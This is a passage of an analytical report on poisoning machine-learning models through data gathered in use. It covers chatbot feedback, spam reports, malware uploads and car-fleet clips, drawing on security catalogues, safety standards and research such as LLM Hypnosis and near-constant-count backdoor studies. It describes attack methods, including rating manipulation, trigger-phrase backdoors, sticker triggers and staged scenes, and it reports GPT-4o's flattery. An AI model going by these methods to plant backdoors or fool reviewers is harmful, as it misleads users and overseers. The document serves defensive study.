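OWASP classifies data poisoning as a development-time threat, a group that covers attacks on the engineering environment and the supply chain, because training data are usually present only during development. The guidance makes an exception for models that keep training on data they record in use, since some of their training data are in the runtime environment and need protection there. An older edition of the OWASP chapter has the same heading and exception, so the problem has been known for some time.

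The list of poisoning routes goes further than the exception by including "manipulating data entry in operation", alongside tampering with stored data, data in transit and data at a supplier. In the example given, someone creates fake accounts and posts positive reviews so that a shop's model recommends certain products more often. This is field-data poisoning, although the list doesn't use that term and appears under a heading about development.

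The heading matters because OWASP also groups protective measures under it. For the development environment, these include encryption, restricted access, checksums and logs that show suspicious changes to data, such as changes made outside office hours. These measures help keep a clip unchanged after it arrives. The clips from April are genuine recordings of real signs, and nobody altered them afterwards, so every checksum would match. The protections have the same limit when they are applied elsewhere under the runtime exception. OWASP also lists data quality checks, which have a better chance of catching a 30 sign labelled 80.

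The guidance gives an invented example in which an attacker breaks into a training database and adds pictures of houses labelled "fighter plane", so that an autonomous missile will attack houses. A good test set might reveal this. The attacker could instead use only houses with white crosses on their doors, which no test set is likely to contain, and later make sure that such houses exist. The white crosses serve the same purpose as the yellow stickers, but the attackers get in differently, so better protection of the database would have stopped only the attack with the crosses.

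It is also unclear whether the exception covers quarterly retraining, which few people would call continuous. Elsewhere in the chapter, OWASP states more broadly that training data collected at runtime are "under poisoning threat". The car maker should rely on this broader statement, because an attacker can place samples just as easily whether the next training run is an hour or three months away.

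The same guidance defines data poisoning as an attacker manipulating the data a model learns from in order to affect its behaviour. OWASP also calls these "causative attacks". The definition does not depend on the phase, so it covers any hostile input that can change what the model learns, including the March stickers. It does require an attacker. OWASP regards accidentally false training data as a real risk but places it outside security, so a chatbot that learns flattery from sincere ratings would have to be covered in a different analysis.

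### What an analyst can miss

In the road-sign case, the attacker acts in March, the weights change in May and the harm comes in October. None of the three catalogues consistently sorts poisoning by the date of the attacker's act. If one did, the stickers would count as an attack on a product in operation, and so would all three real cases in the NIST taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues describe their stages as the times when attackers mount their attacks, but their examples fit only if the stage depends on when the sample affects the weights. In its heading, OWASP treats both the attacker's act and its effect on the weights as part of development, with an exception for cases where they are not.

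| Catalogue | Data poisoning sorted by | Heading for the March stickers | What an analyst may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | The time of the effect on the model | Training stage | The attacker may need only ordinary use of the product |
| MITRE | The attacker's goal | Persistence | There may be no break-in to detect, and there may be weeks in which to inspect the data |
| OWASP | The phase in which training data usually exist | Development-time threats | Unaltered recordings can show a scene that an attacker has altered |

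Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by goal, separating those that make a system unavailable, those that make it produce the attacker's chosen errors, and those that compromise privacy. The October crash belongs to the second group whichever stage the analyst assigns to the stickers. They state that an availability attack may begin in either stage, although users typically feel its impact in deployment. Saying the same of backdoor attacks would remove most of the difficulty with retrained models.

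Until the catalogues change, an analyst can add columns to any of them to record, for each poisoning threat, the intake channel and when an attacker could use it, the training run that would first include the samples, the conditions under which the harm would occur, and the attacker's likely aim. For the car maker, the channel would be uploads of hard-to-read signs, which an attacker could use at any time. The samples would first enter the next quarterly run, the harm would occur when any car with the new release encounters a stickered sign, and the likely aim would be a wrong speed. For an online learner, the entry for the training run would be "at once".

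## Poisoning through user feedback and submitted samples

There is good evidence that outsiders sent hostile material in all three real cases in the NIST taxonomy (Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal). The evidence that a model learned from it is much weaker, and most of what researchers know about this comes from experiments.

### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. CNN (2016) described it as one central program that picked up new language from the people who talked to it. Tay began posting praise of Hitler and hatred of feminists, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch.

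Many users began their messages with "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever text followed. According to CNN, others found a way to make Tay agree with hateful statements. Neither trick requires any learning, because a model with fixed weights can also copy a sentence or agree with a leading question.

Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day from public posts on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Members of the message board 4chan started baiting Tay at 11 in the morning and got many absurd replies, but he saw no sign that they had corrupted it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the repeat command by chance, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. Thomas first wrote that the repeated text had entered Tay's language system, where Tay could reuse it in later conversations. This would have been poisoning,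 but he soon withdrew the claim because he found no evidence that Tay had used the text again.

A second blog post, flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, argues that Tay was "backdoored, not turned", and blames a scripted rule left over from an older chatbot library. "Backdoor" here means a hidden command programmers wrote, rather than a behaviour the model learned. Neither blogger had seen Tay's code, but if this account is right, Microsoft could have repaired Tay by deleting the rule, without retraining it.

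Some of the posts do not fit the explanation. Ingram (2016), writing in Fortune, reported that Tay denied the Holocaust when answering users' questions. Thomas himself found a clumsy, offensive post linking a comedian's atheism to Hitler, with no repeat command before it. He thought it typical of a program that builds sentences from a large body of text. Such a sentence could have come from the text Microsoft used before the launch rather than from users.

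Someone trying to show that users poisoned Tay would have to ask it the same question before and after the hostile messages, from an account that had sent none of them. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Microsoft's statements at the time fit either explanation. The company said in the statement Ingram quoted that some responses were inappropriate "as it learns". A spokesperson said in another, reported in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". MITRE's breakdown, in which repeated messages skewed Tay's dataset, therefore goes beyond the public evidence.

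Thomas also quotes a developer whose small chatbot turned racist a day or two after he activated it. From his logs, the developer attributed this to one particularly vitriolic user. The bot improved over the next few months but still lapsed occasionally. This is only an anecdote from a web forum, but it describes two things missing from the public record on Tay: a log of who taught the bot, and bad behaviour that outlasted the conversation.

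### Gmail and VirusTotal

A spam filter can learn from its users' corrections. Someone who marks a genuine message in the spam folder as "not spam" gives the filter a labelled example, and a spammer with many accounts can give spam the same label. Bursztein (2018), who worked on fighting abuse at Google, calls this kind of attack "model skewing" because the attacker tries to move the boundary between what the filter accepts and rejects. He describes it as the most common type of poisoning he and his colleagues observed. Spammers reported large amounts of spam in Gmail as not spam, and Google counted at least four big attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

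Google is the only source for these attempts, but there is little reason to doubt that they happened, because it could see the reports arrive. It has not shown how much the attempts changed the filter, if at all, and it could discount any that it noticed.

Experiments had already shown that a spam filter can fail in this way. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the open-source filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They also designed a targeted attack that stopped victims from receiving particular emails. One percent may be a few dozen messages for a filter trained on one person's mail, but it would be an enormous number for Gmail, which may be why the spammers worked in bulk.

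VirusTotal lets anyone upload a suspicious file, scans it with many companies' antivirus programs and shares the verdicts. Other firms train malware detectors on these files and verdicts, so an upload can become a training sample whose label the uploader did not choose. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed many similar uploads from one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. The uploaded files shared between 74% and 98% of their code and all had the same compile time. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone had used a code-rewriting tool called metame to turn an original file into many mutants.

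Most of the mutants would not run, so they were useless as ransomware. In an early text of the case, *added VirusTotal case-study*, Christiaan Beek of McAfee reported that several antivirus companies nevertheless began to classify them as members of the family. Beek also wrote that the mutants poisoned the dataset behind the companies' models, but he included no test of any model before and after the mutants were submitted, and no other published evidence shows that a model changed. The verdicts may have come from detectors that were already trained, or from hand-written rules, that reacted to familiar code. In that case, the products misclassified the files at the time, and the error would have entered a later release only if someone trained on them.

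Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since demonstrated the missing step in a controlled study. They insert small malicious patterns into harmless programs, which antivirus engines then flag as malware. A detector trained on these verdicts learns from false labels. The attacker alters the sample, and somebody else's labelling program assigns the wrong label. The study makes poisoning through VirusTotal credible, but it does not establish what the ransomware mutants did.

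### A user who can only ask and rate

A chatbot user has less control than someone who uploads files, because the model writes the answers and the user only rates them. Most earlier experiments on poisoned preference data, the records of which answers people prefer, gave the attacker more control than that. In 2023, for example, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data for a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will like and whose scores guide the chatbot's training.

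*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the model's answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The attacker writes prompts that the model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes falsely, then approves the false answers and rejects the true ones. The developer later tunes the model on these ratings along with those from other users. The attack needs both kinds of answer, because the attacker has nothing to approve if the model never gives the false answer, and tuning has little to change if the model always gives it.

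Hillel and colleagues simulated the developer's side as well. They built training sets of prompts, answers and ratings, and used a public collection of preference data in place of honest users. For most experiments they tuned the model with KTO, a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. KTO compares how likely an answer is under the new model and under the original one, and treats the logarithm of the ratio as the answer's reward:

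*r* = log(*p*new / *p*original)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so *r* is 0. If training raises the probability of an answer from 40% to 60%, *r* rises to about 0.41. KTO pushes *r* up for approved answers and down for rejected ones, regardless of whether they are true, and it also discourages the model from drifting too far from the original.

The table below shows how often, in percent, the tuned model chose or produced what the attacker wanted when 200 of its 2,000 training samples were poisoned.

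| What the attacker tried to teach | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about invented animals | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Little effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |
| False claims about invented animals, with DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |

The multiple-choice questions had one true and one false answer, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. With the rise from 5% to 51%, the model therefore went from rarely choosing the false answer to choosing it about as often as if it were guessing. The 65% figure came from a variant in which the attacker's prompts also contained the question that other users would later ask.

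When Hillel and colleagues lifted the restriction and put false answers directly into the training set, the model chose the false claim 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Rating alone had a good part of this effect when the model had to choose between two answers, but very little of it when the model had to answer in its own words. Using more poisoned samples strengthened the attack somewhat. When 5,000 of 10,000 samples were poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer in 16% of open-ended tests, but a real attacker is unlikely to supply half of a company's ratings.

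Insecure code was the exception. The attacker taught the model to write code that switches off a security check when contacting another computer, which can let an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write the code both ways, so training only had to make the insecure way more likely, whereas the claims about animals contradicted its usual answers. If they are right, coding assistants that learn from accepted and rejected suggestions, such as Cursor's, deserve more concern than the animal results suggest. However, Hillel and colleagues did not test Cursor's training method.

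Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a release test of that kind would have missed the poisoning. The attack also needs no trigger, so any user who asks about the subject can receive the false answer.

Besides the weak open-ended effects, the results are limited by the size of the models tested. The main tests used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights, and a second open model of about the same size served as a check. Both are small by current standards. Commercial companies may also filter their ratings in ways that outsiders cannot test. Hillel and colleagues tried the first step of the attack on GPT-5, a much stronger model, which gave the false answer 43% of the time. Nobody then trained GPT-5 on the ratings, so this result shows only that a user can get false answers to rate.

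The last row of the table shows the result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. Hillel and colleagues call its results "comparable" to those of KTO, but 11% is far below 51%, and it is unclear from their wording whether the 11% is the rate itself or the increase. The experiment suggests that DPO does not remove the weakness entirely, and that the choice of training method may greatly affect an attacker's chances.

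### Why the number can matter more than the share

Hillel and colleagues used the false financial news to test whether clean samples from honest users would offset poisoned ones. When they mixed 100 poisoned samples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. They attribute the high 34% baseline to small models' tendency to guess about finance, and argue that it makes the result conservative. One could equally argue that a model that is already unsure is easier to sway.

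Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the same hope at a much larger scale. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

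The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attacker needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-weight model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. At that share, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

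Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. Fine-tuning more closely resembles retraining on user data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present. Whether the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned samples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

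A likely reason is that clean samples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not correct the model's learned response to it. Hillel and colleagues explain their own result similarly. Hostile ratings on one subject all shift the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and do not counteract them.

If this explanation is right, the share should still matter when honest users supply data on the same behavior the attacker wants to change. Every honest "not spam" report helps hold the filter's boundary in place, so a spammer who attacks the whole filter competes with all the honest users. Hardly anyone but the attacker, however, will rate answers about an invented animal. The clean data in the finance experiment were general preference data, so a product with many users who ask about the stock market might resist better. The car maker's sticker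 is like the invented animal, since few honest clips show one. If image models behave as language models do, which Souly and colleagues did not test, doubling the fleet would give little protection.

The attacker in the study by Souly and colleagues could write whole documents, which a user with a rating button cannot do, so the number 250 does not carry over to ratings. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the poison had been mixed in. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training would survive the later rounds that turn a language model into a commercial chatbot.

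In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) infer from this result that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size", but the experiments stopped at 13 billion weights. They also report a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed hostile text in public code repositories and later used it to get past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. Public code is not field data, but if the account is accurate, an outsider poisoned a major commercial model without entering the company's network.

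### GPT-4o and the weight of a rating

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, then withdrew it within days. No attacker was involved. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had held flattery in check. Some testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but the measured results looked good, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. The update included other changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

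The episode shows that ratings can noticeably alter a major product. But a very large number of people had leaned the same way without coordinating, so it isn't evidence that a small group could have done the same. In both cases, the effect depends on how much weight the developer gives to the ratings.

Suppose a developer scores each answer as (1 − *w*)*Q* + *wU*, where *U* is the share of users who approve, *Q* is a separate quality score, and *w* is the weight of the ratings. In the earlier business plan example, 70% of users approved of the flattering answer and 50% of the critical one. If their quality scores are 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer earns 0.4 + 0.3*w* and the critical one 0.6 − 0.1*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.5, so training favours the critical answer below that weight and the flattering one above it.

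If attackers supply a tenth of the ratings, approving every flattering answer and rejecting every critical one, approval of flattery rises from 70% to 73% and approval of criticism falls from 50% to 45%. The model now favours flattery once the weight exceeds about 0.42. A weight of 0.45 would have been safe with sincere users alone, but the attackers' ratings would turn the model towards flattery.

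A lower weight on user ratings therefore gives some protection against both sincere and hostile ratings, but the model learns less about what users find useful. It gives much less protection against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. If the quality score *Q* does not distinguish a true claim about an obscure subject from a false one, the ratings determine which answer is favored at any weight above zero.

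## Field monitoring as a way in for hostile data

Chatbot companies get feedback from users who press a button, whereas car makers get much of theirs from software in the car that selects which scenes to upload. The main safety standards for driver assistance require makers to keep looking, after sale, for scenes their products handle badly. A maker that does this well will collect strange scenes from public roads and retrain on them, so an attacker can try to poison the training data by staging such scenes.

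### Hazards without a breakdown

Car safety engineers long concentrated on malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a crashed program. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers these in ISO 26262. But a camera with no fault can still misread a sign in low sun. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers such cases under the heading of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

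ISO calls the weakness behind such a hazard a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. A triggering condition is whatever in the scene activates that weakness. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is the set of circumstances that led to the mistake. A backdoor's trigger works in much the same way, except that somebody has planted both the weakness and the condition that activates it.

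SOTIF engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the goal is to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown. Test drives and simulation do part of this before release, but they may never finish, because there may be a great many kinds of triggering event that are each very rare. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of these events before release may then be too expensive, and calls field monitoring essential.

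The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 has a clause on the operation phase. ISO's free preview gives only the clause's headings, which include topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) summarise the standard in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* and report that makers must define a field monitoring process, which includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. Makers then feed any new problems back into the SOTIF process, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes, and may change the function as a result.

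Checking the risk estimate is harder if someone can choose when the system fails. Betschinske and colleagues follow an example in ISO 21448 that models false emergency braking with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing no event in *d* kilometres is e^(−λ*d*). Suppose a fleet drives 300 million km without an event. If the true rate were one per 100 million km, the chance of this would be e^(−3), or about 5%, so engineers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

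A backdoor violates both assumptions. In the invented case, if a road crew had removed the March stickers, the July release could have driven 300 million km by October without misreading a stickered sign. The engineers would have taken this as evidence of safety, although the record would have been clean only because nobody had put up a new sticker.

ISO 21448 does not apply to cybersecurity threats, and its definition of misuse excludes use intended to cause harm. An overview table in the standard assigns attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, and the effects of the vehicle's surroundings, including other road users and passive infrastructure, to SOTIF. A sticker that an attacker puts on a road sign changes passive infrastructure, so it could belong under either heading. An engineer who sees only the clip cannot tell who put the sticker there and will probably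 treat it as an ordinary SOTIF issue.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024 ISO extended both safety standards to AI in vehicles with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. PAS stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a stop-sign detector and lists its requirements for data. Makers must define a dataset lifecycle, from collection to maintenance, that accounts for weaknesses that appear after deployment. They must also analyse the datasets for shortcomings that could make the system unsafe, and specify countermeasures. A maker that learns from its fleet that stickered signs confuse the detector therefore has good reason to put more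 of them into the next training set.

Hawkins also requires an equal number of samples for each kind of road sign. He notes that the samples of most interest for safety tend to be rare in data gathered during normal operation. His example dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class if divided equally. Sixty hostile images in one class would make up about 0.1% of the dataset but 5% of that class.

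The specification's clause on operation has headings for field data collection, field risk evaluation, and retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. All About Industries, a trade publication, says the clause mandates continuous monitoring, in which makers collect field data, detect anomalies and send out controlled updates. The retraining loop is thus recommended as a safety measure. Separate vehicle regulations govern the approval of updates. LHP, an engineering company, lists field monitoring data and training data as separate types of data under the specification. A maker that keeps them separate has an obvious point at which to check a clip, when it moves from the monitoring data to the training data.

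A public draft from August 2024 has headings on out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike those in training), robust learning and modifying a model in response to monitoring. None of the headings mentions poisoning, though the text under "Robust learning" could cover it. The published scope excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle and says that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. The labelling program that read a 30 as an 80 would normally be both an outside element and such a tool. Interactions with outside elements are in scope if they can affect the vehicle's safety, and another clause deals with confidence in development tools. The maker therefore cannot ignore the program, but will have to look elsewhere for detailed guidance on building one that an attacker cannot fool.

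It is also unclear how many makers follow the specification. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, held twelve first-round interviews with industry professionals and researchers. Some interviewees knew the specification, but their organisations mostly had no formal framework for meeting it, and no law requires them to. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is across the industry.

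Some of the relevant software may also escape close analysis. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily someone can control it. Hazards with low combined ratings need only ordinary quality management. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that teams wrongly treat components in this category as irrelevant to SOTIF. Their example is a hands-off driving feature that is put in this category because the driver remains responsible, though it could still contribute to severe injuries. They say the category also includes data pipelines that feed perception models. A sign recogniser could get the same rating in a car whose driver remains responsible, and its makers might then pay little attention to where its clips come from.

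### How a fleet chooses its clips

BMW's rules for saving clips respond to events such as a sudden swerve. At a computer-vision conference in 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described a much longer list of 221 rules written by the company's engineers. Some saved a clip when the radar and the cameras disagreed, or when a detected object flickered in and out of view. After several rounds of collection and retraining, Tesla had a dataset of about a million short clips.

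Karpathy also said that Tesla labelled such clips after the drive, using large models on the company's computers. These models could use later frames to interpret earlier ones. If a truck hides a car for a second, for example, later frames show where the car comes out. Later frames help less against a sticker on a sign, because the sticker is in every frame. But they do include a close view of the sign as the car passes, so the sticker has to work at short range too.

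Other engineers have recommended selecting data in a similar way. *Organization of machine learning based product development* (2019), a proposal for applying the safety standards to machine learning, calls for field monitoring that can detect out-of-distribution samples and respond to events defined in advance. It also recommends tying monitoring closely to change management, so that findings from the fleet lead to updates.

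An attacker can exploit either kind of rule. A rule based on the model's uncertainty responds to anything that makes a sign hard to read, and an attacker who owns the same type of car can try out stickers and watch the speed limit on the dashboard. The dashboard shows whether the car misreads the sign, but not directly whether it uploads the clip. A rule based on the driver's behaviour is easier to exploit. If hard swerves trigger uploads, the attacker can consent to data collection, drive past the stickered sign and swerve.

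### How selection concentrates hostile scenes

Suppose that a share *p* of all the scenes a fleet passes are hostile. A car uploads a hostile scene with probability *u* and an ordinary scene with probability *v*. Out of *N* scenes, *Npu* are hostile and uploaded, and *N*(1 − *p*)*v* are ordinary and uploaded. Dividing the hostile uploads by all uploads gives their share of what the maker receives:

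share = *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*)

If one scene in a million is hostile, and the cars upload half of the hostile scenes but only one in 10,000 of the ordinary ones, hostile scenes make up about 0.5% of the upload. That is some 5,000 times their share on the road. While they remain a small part of the upload, this factor is close to *u*/*v*, the ratio of the two upload rates, so it depends on how strongly the selection favours hostile scenes and hardly at all on how rare they are.

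The invented car maker has 200,000 cars. If each car passes 5,000 signs in a quarter, the fleet makes a billion passes. If one pass in a million is of a hostile sign, that makes 1,000 hostile passes. An attacker could produce that many with little work. If four of the maker's cars a day pass each of three stickered signs, they make 1,080 passes in 90 days. The table shows what happens when ordinary signs become less likely to cause an upload, with *p* and *u* unchanged.

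| Chance of uploading an ordinary sign | Ordinary clips | Hostile clips | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 4.8% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 500 | 33% |

As the recogniser gets better at ordinary signs, it is uncertain about fewer of them, which puts the maker in a lower row of the table. The hostile share of the uploaded data can therefore rise as the product improves, unless the recogniser also gets better at reading stickered signs.

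In the second row, the maker receives 500 hostile clips among about 100,500. A random sample of the same size from the billion passes would contain 0.1 hostile clips on average, so most likely none. The number of hostile clips may matter more than their share, since Souly and colleagues found that backdoors in language models depend mainly on the number of poisoned samples. Nobody has established how many clips it would take to plant a backdoor in a sign recogniser.

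However, the 500 clips would show only three signs. They would differ in light, weather and distance, but a maker that kept only a few clips per place would remove most of them. The formula also assumes that every hostile scene is equally likely to be uploaded, but a real sticker might work only at certain times of day.

Random selection would remove the enrichment, but also most of the benefit of monitoring, because the scenes SOTIF engineers most want are rare and a random sample of ordinary driving would contain very few of them.

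### Physical objects as triggers

Clips in the training set only help an attacker if a model can learn a backdoor from a physical object and respond to that object on a real road. Gu and colleagues tested this for road signs in BadNets. They trained a detector on photographs of American signs to find each sign and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. They added a trigger to some stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs. For the trigger, they tried a small image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a sticky note.

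The backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of the stop signs with the added image as speed-limit signs, but did about as well as a clean detector on unaltered pictures. Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a pattern added by computer can also work on a real object, but one photograph of one sign is little evidence of how reliably it would do so in rain or at speed.

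In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Han and colleagues used common objects such as traffic cones as triggers. These could make a poisoned lane detector misplace the lane and send the car off the road or into the oncoming lane. They tested the attack on public datasets and physical vehicles. Traffic cones would arouse even less suspicion than stickers because they belong on roads.

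In both studies, the researchers prepared the poisoned training samples themselves. The experiments therefore give better support to the last part of the invented case, in which a poisoned recogniser responds to a sticker, than to the first part, in which the poisoned data arrives through the fleet.

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a real case in which an attacker poisoned a car maker's model through its fleet. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare or difficult, since outsiders cannot inspect the makers' training data.

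### Would a reviewer notice?

A car maker might reply that its staff look at unusual clips and that a staged scene would stand out. The numbers partly support this, because selection also concentrates hostile clips for the reviewers. If 0.5% of the selected clips are hostile, a random check of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none, but a check of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance. One person spending 30 seconds per clip could look at all 100,500 in about 840 hours, or five months of full-time work. A large maker could afford that for road signs alone, but probably not for everything its cars record.

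The reviewer also has to recognise the problem. A sample of 1,000 clips would contain about five of the stickered signs. Someone who compares each sign with its label would see that a 30 sign is labelled 80, correct the five labels and perhaps count them as ordinary labelling errors. The other 495 clips would keep their wrong labels unless the reviewer noticed that all five signs had a sticker and searched for more.

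A reviewer would have no reason to suspect an attack from a single clip. People put stickers on road signs for many reasons, and Hawkins lists minor damage, severe damage and partly hidden signs among the conditions that training data should cover. A reviewer who follows his example might welcome a stickered sign as a useful rare sample. Reviewers cannot treat rarity as a warning either, because the fleet's selection rules are meant to find rare scenes.

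Scenario analysis gives the maker a better chance, because engineers who follow SOTIF should ask why the recogniser was uncertain and may identify the yellow sticker as a triggering condition. The usual remedy would be to collect more pictures of stickered signs and train on them. This strengthens the backdoor if the labels are wrong, but if someone has checked that the labels are correct, the same pictures teach the recogniser to read a 30 despite the sticker.

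The final tests are less likely to help, since they may include few stickered signs or none. Hawkins has separate staff assemble the verification data, including especially difficult images, but they would have no particular reason to include signs with yellow stickers.

Careful labelling therefore stops the attack in the invented case, provided that it covers nearly all the clips. A patient attacker could try a clean-label version by putting yellow stickers only on signs that read 80. Learning to use the sticker would help the recogniser little on clean signs, because the digits already give the answer. It would help more on faded signs, which are also more likely to cause an upload. The attempt might fail, but the reviewers would find a correct label on every clip.

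## What changes when the model learns continuously

In the invented case, the attacker puts up stickers in March and cannot tell until July whether they have changed the recogniser. If all the maker's cars instead shared one recogniser that learned from each sign as they passed it, the attacker could put up a sticker, check its effect on a car's dashboard, and change the sticker if nothing happened. This might shorten the attack from months to an afternoon.

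When a model learns continuously, hostile input can take effect without a new release, so development and operation happen at the same time. The attacker also gets a quick response to every attempt, as users of the chatbot Tay did, whether or not it learned from them.

### Attackers who watch and adapt

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2020) treats the poisoning of a continuously learning model as a control problem. The attacker reads the data stream and steers the model's weights by altering each sample before the model learns from it, but does not know what data will arrive later. One way to attack is to plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first, and plan again when the next sample arrives. In the paper's experiments, attacks found with such methods came close to the best possible ones. However, few outsiders can alter other people's data in transit, and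 a user who can only add samples has less control.

An attacker who knows the current model can also delay the damage. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang and colleagues (2021) first fed image classifiers poisoned batches that left their accuracy intact but made them more sensitive to a later batch. That later batch then caused a sharp drop in accuracy in a single update. An operator who monitored only accuracy would have had no warning, and might afterwards blame the last batch alone.

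### A worked example: the centroid detector

How far an attacker can push a model depends on how much each new sample moves it. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large neural network, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) does so for a much simpler model that security software has often used.

Imagine a centroid detector that guards a web server. It turns each request into a point in space, based on the short strings of characters that the request contains. The centre, *c*, starts as the average of the training requests, and the detector raises an alarm at any request farther than a distance *r* from it. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector also learns from every request it accepts. It moves the centre towards the new point *x* by 1/*n* of the distance between them:

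*c*new = *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*

The attacker wants to send a hostile request that lies outside the sphere of radius *r*, but sending it immediately would set off the alarm. The attacker first sends requests that lie just inside the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the hostile one. Each moves the centre by *r*/*n*, the most that any accepted point can move it. The sphere moves with the centre, so the next point can lie slightly farther out. Once the centre has moved by 3*r*, the detector accepts a request that was originally 4*r* from the centre.

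If *n* stays at 1,000, the attacker needs 3,000 points to shift the centre by 3*r*. Old data gradually loses influence, so the detector can follow changes in traffic. If *n* starts at 1,000 and grows by one with each point, the centre is the average of all the points the detector has accepted, and each new point moves it less than the one before. Together, *i* hostile points move the centre by *r*/1,001 + *r*/1,002 and so on, or roughly *r* ln(1 + *i*/1,000). The attacker then needs about 1,000(e³ − 1) points, or 19,000, for the same shift.

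| Shift of the centre | Hostile points needed if *n* stays at 1,000 | Hostile points needed if *n* grows from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2*r* | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 3*r* | 3,000 | about 19,000 |
| 5*r* | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

The growing average looks much safer, but it loses most of the benefit of learning online. After 19,000 extra points, a new request moves the centre only a twentieth as far as one did at the start, whether an attacker or an honest user sent it. Kloft and Laskov also tried a detector that keeps a fixed number of points and replaces the one nearest to each new arrival, which preserves the variety of the stored data. The attacker's progress was still linear, and faster in data with many dimensions.

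### When honest users supply most of the data

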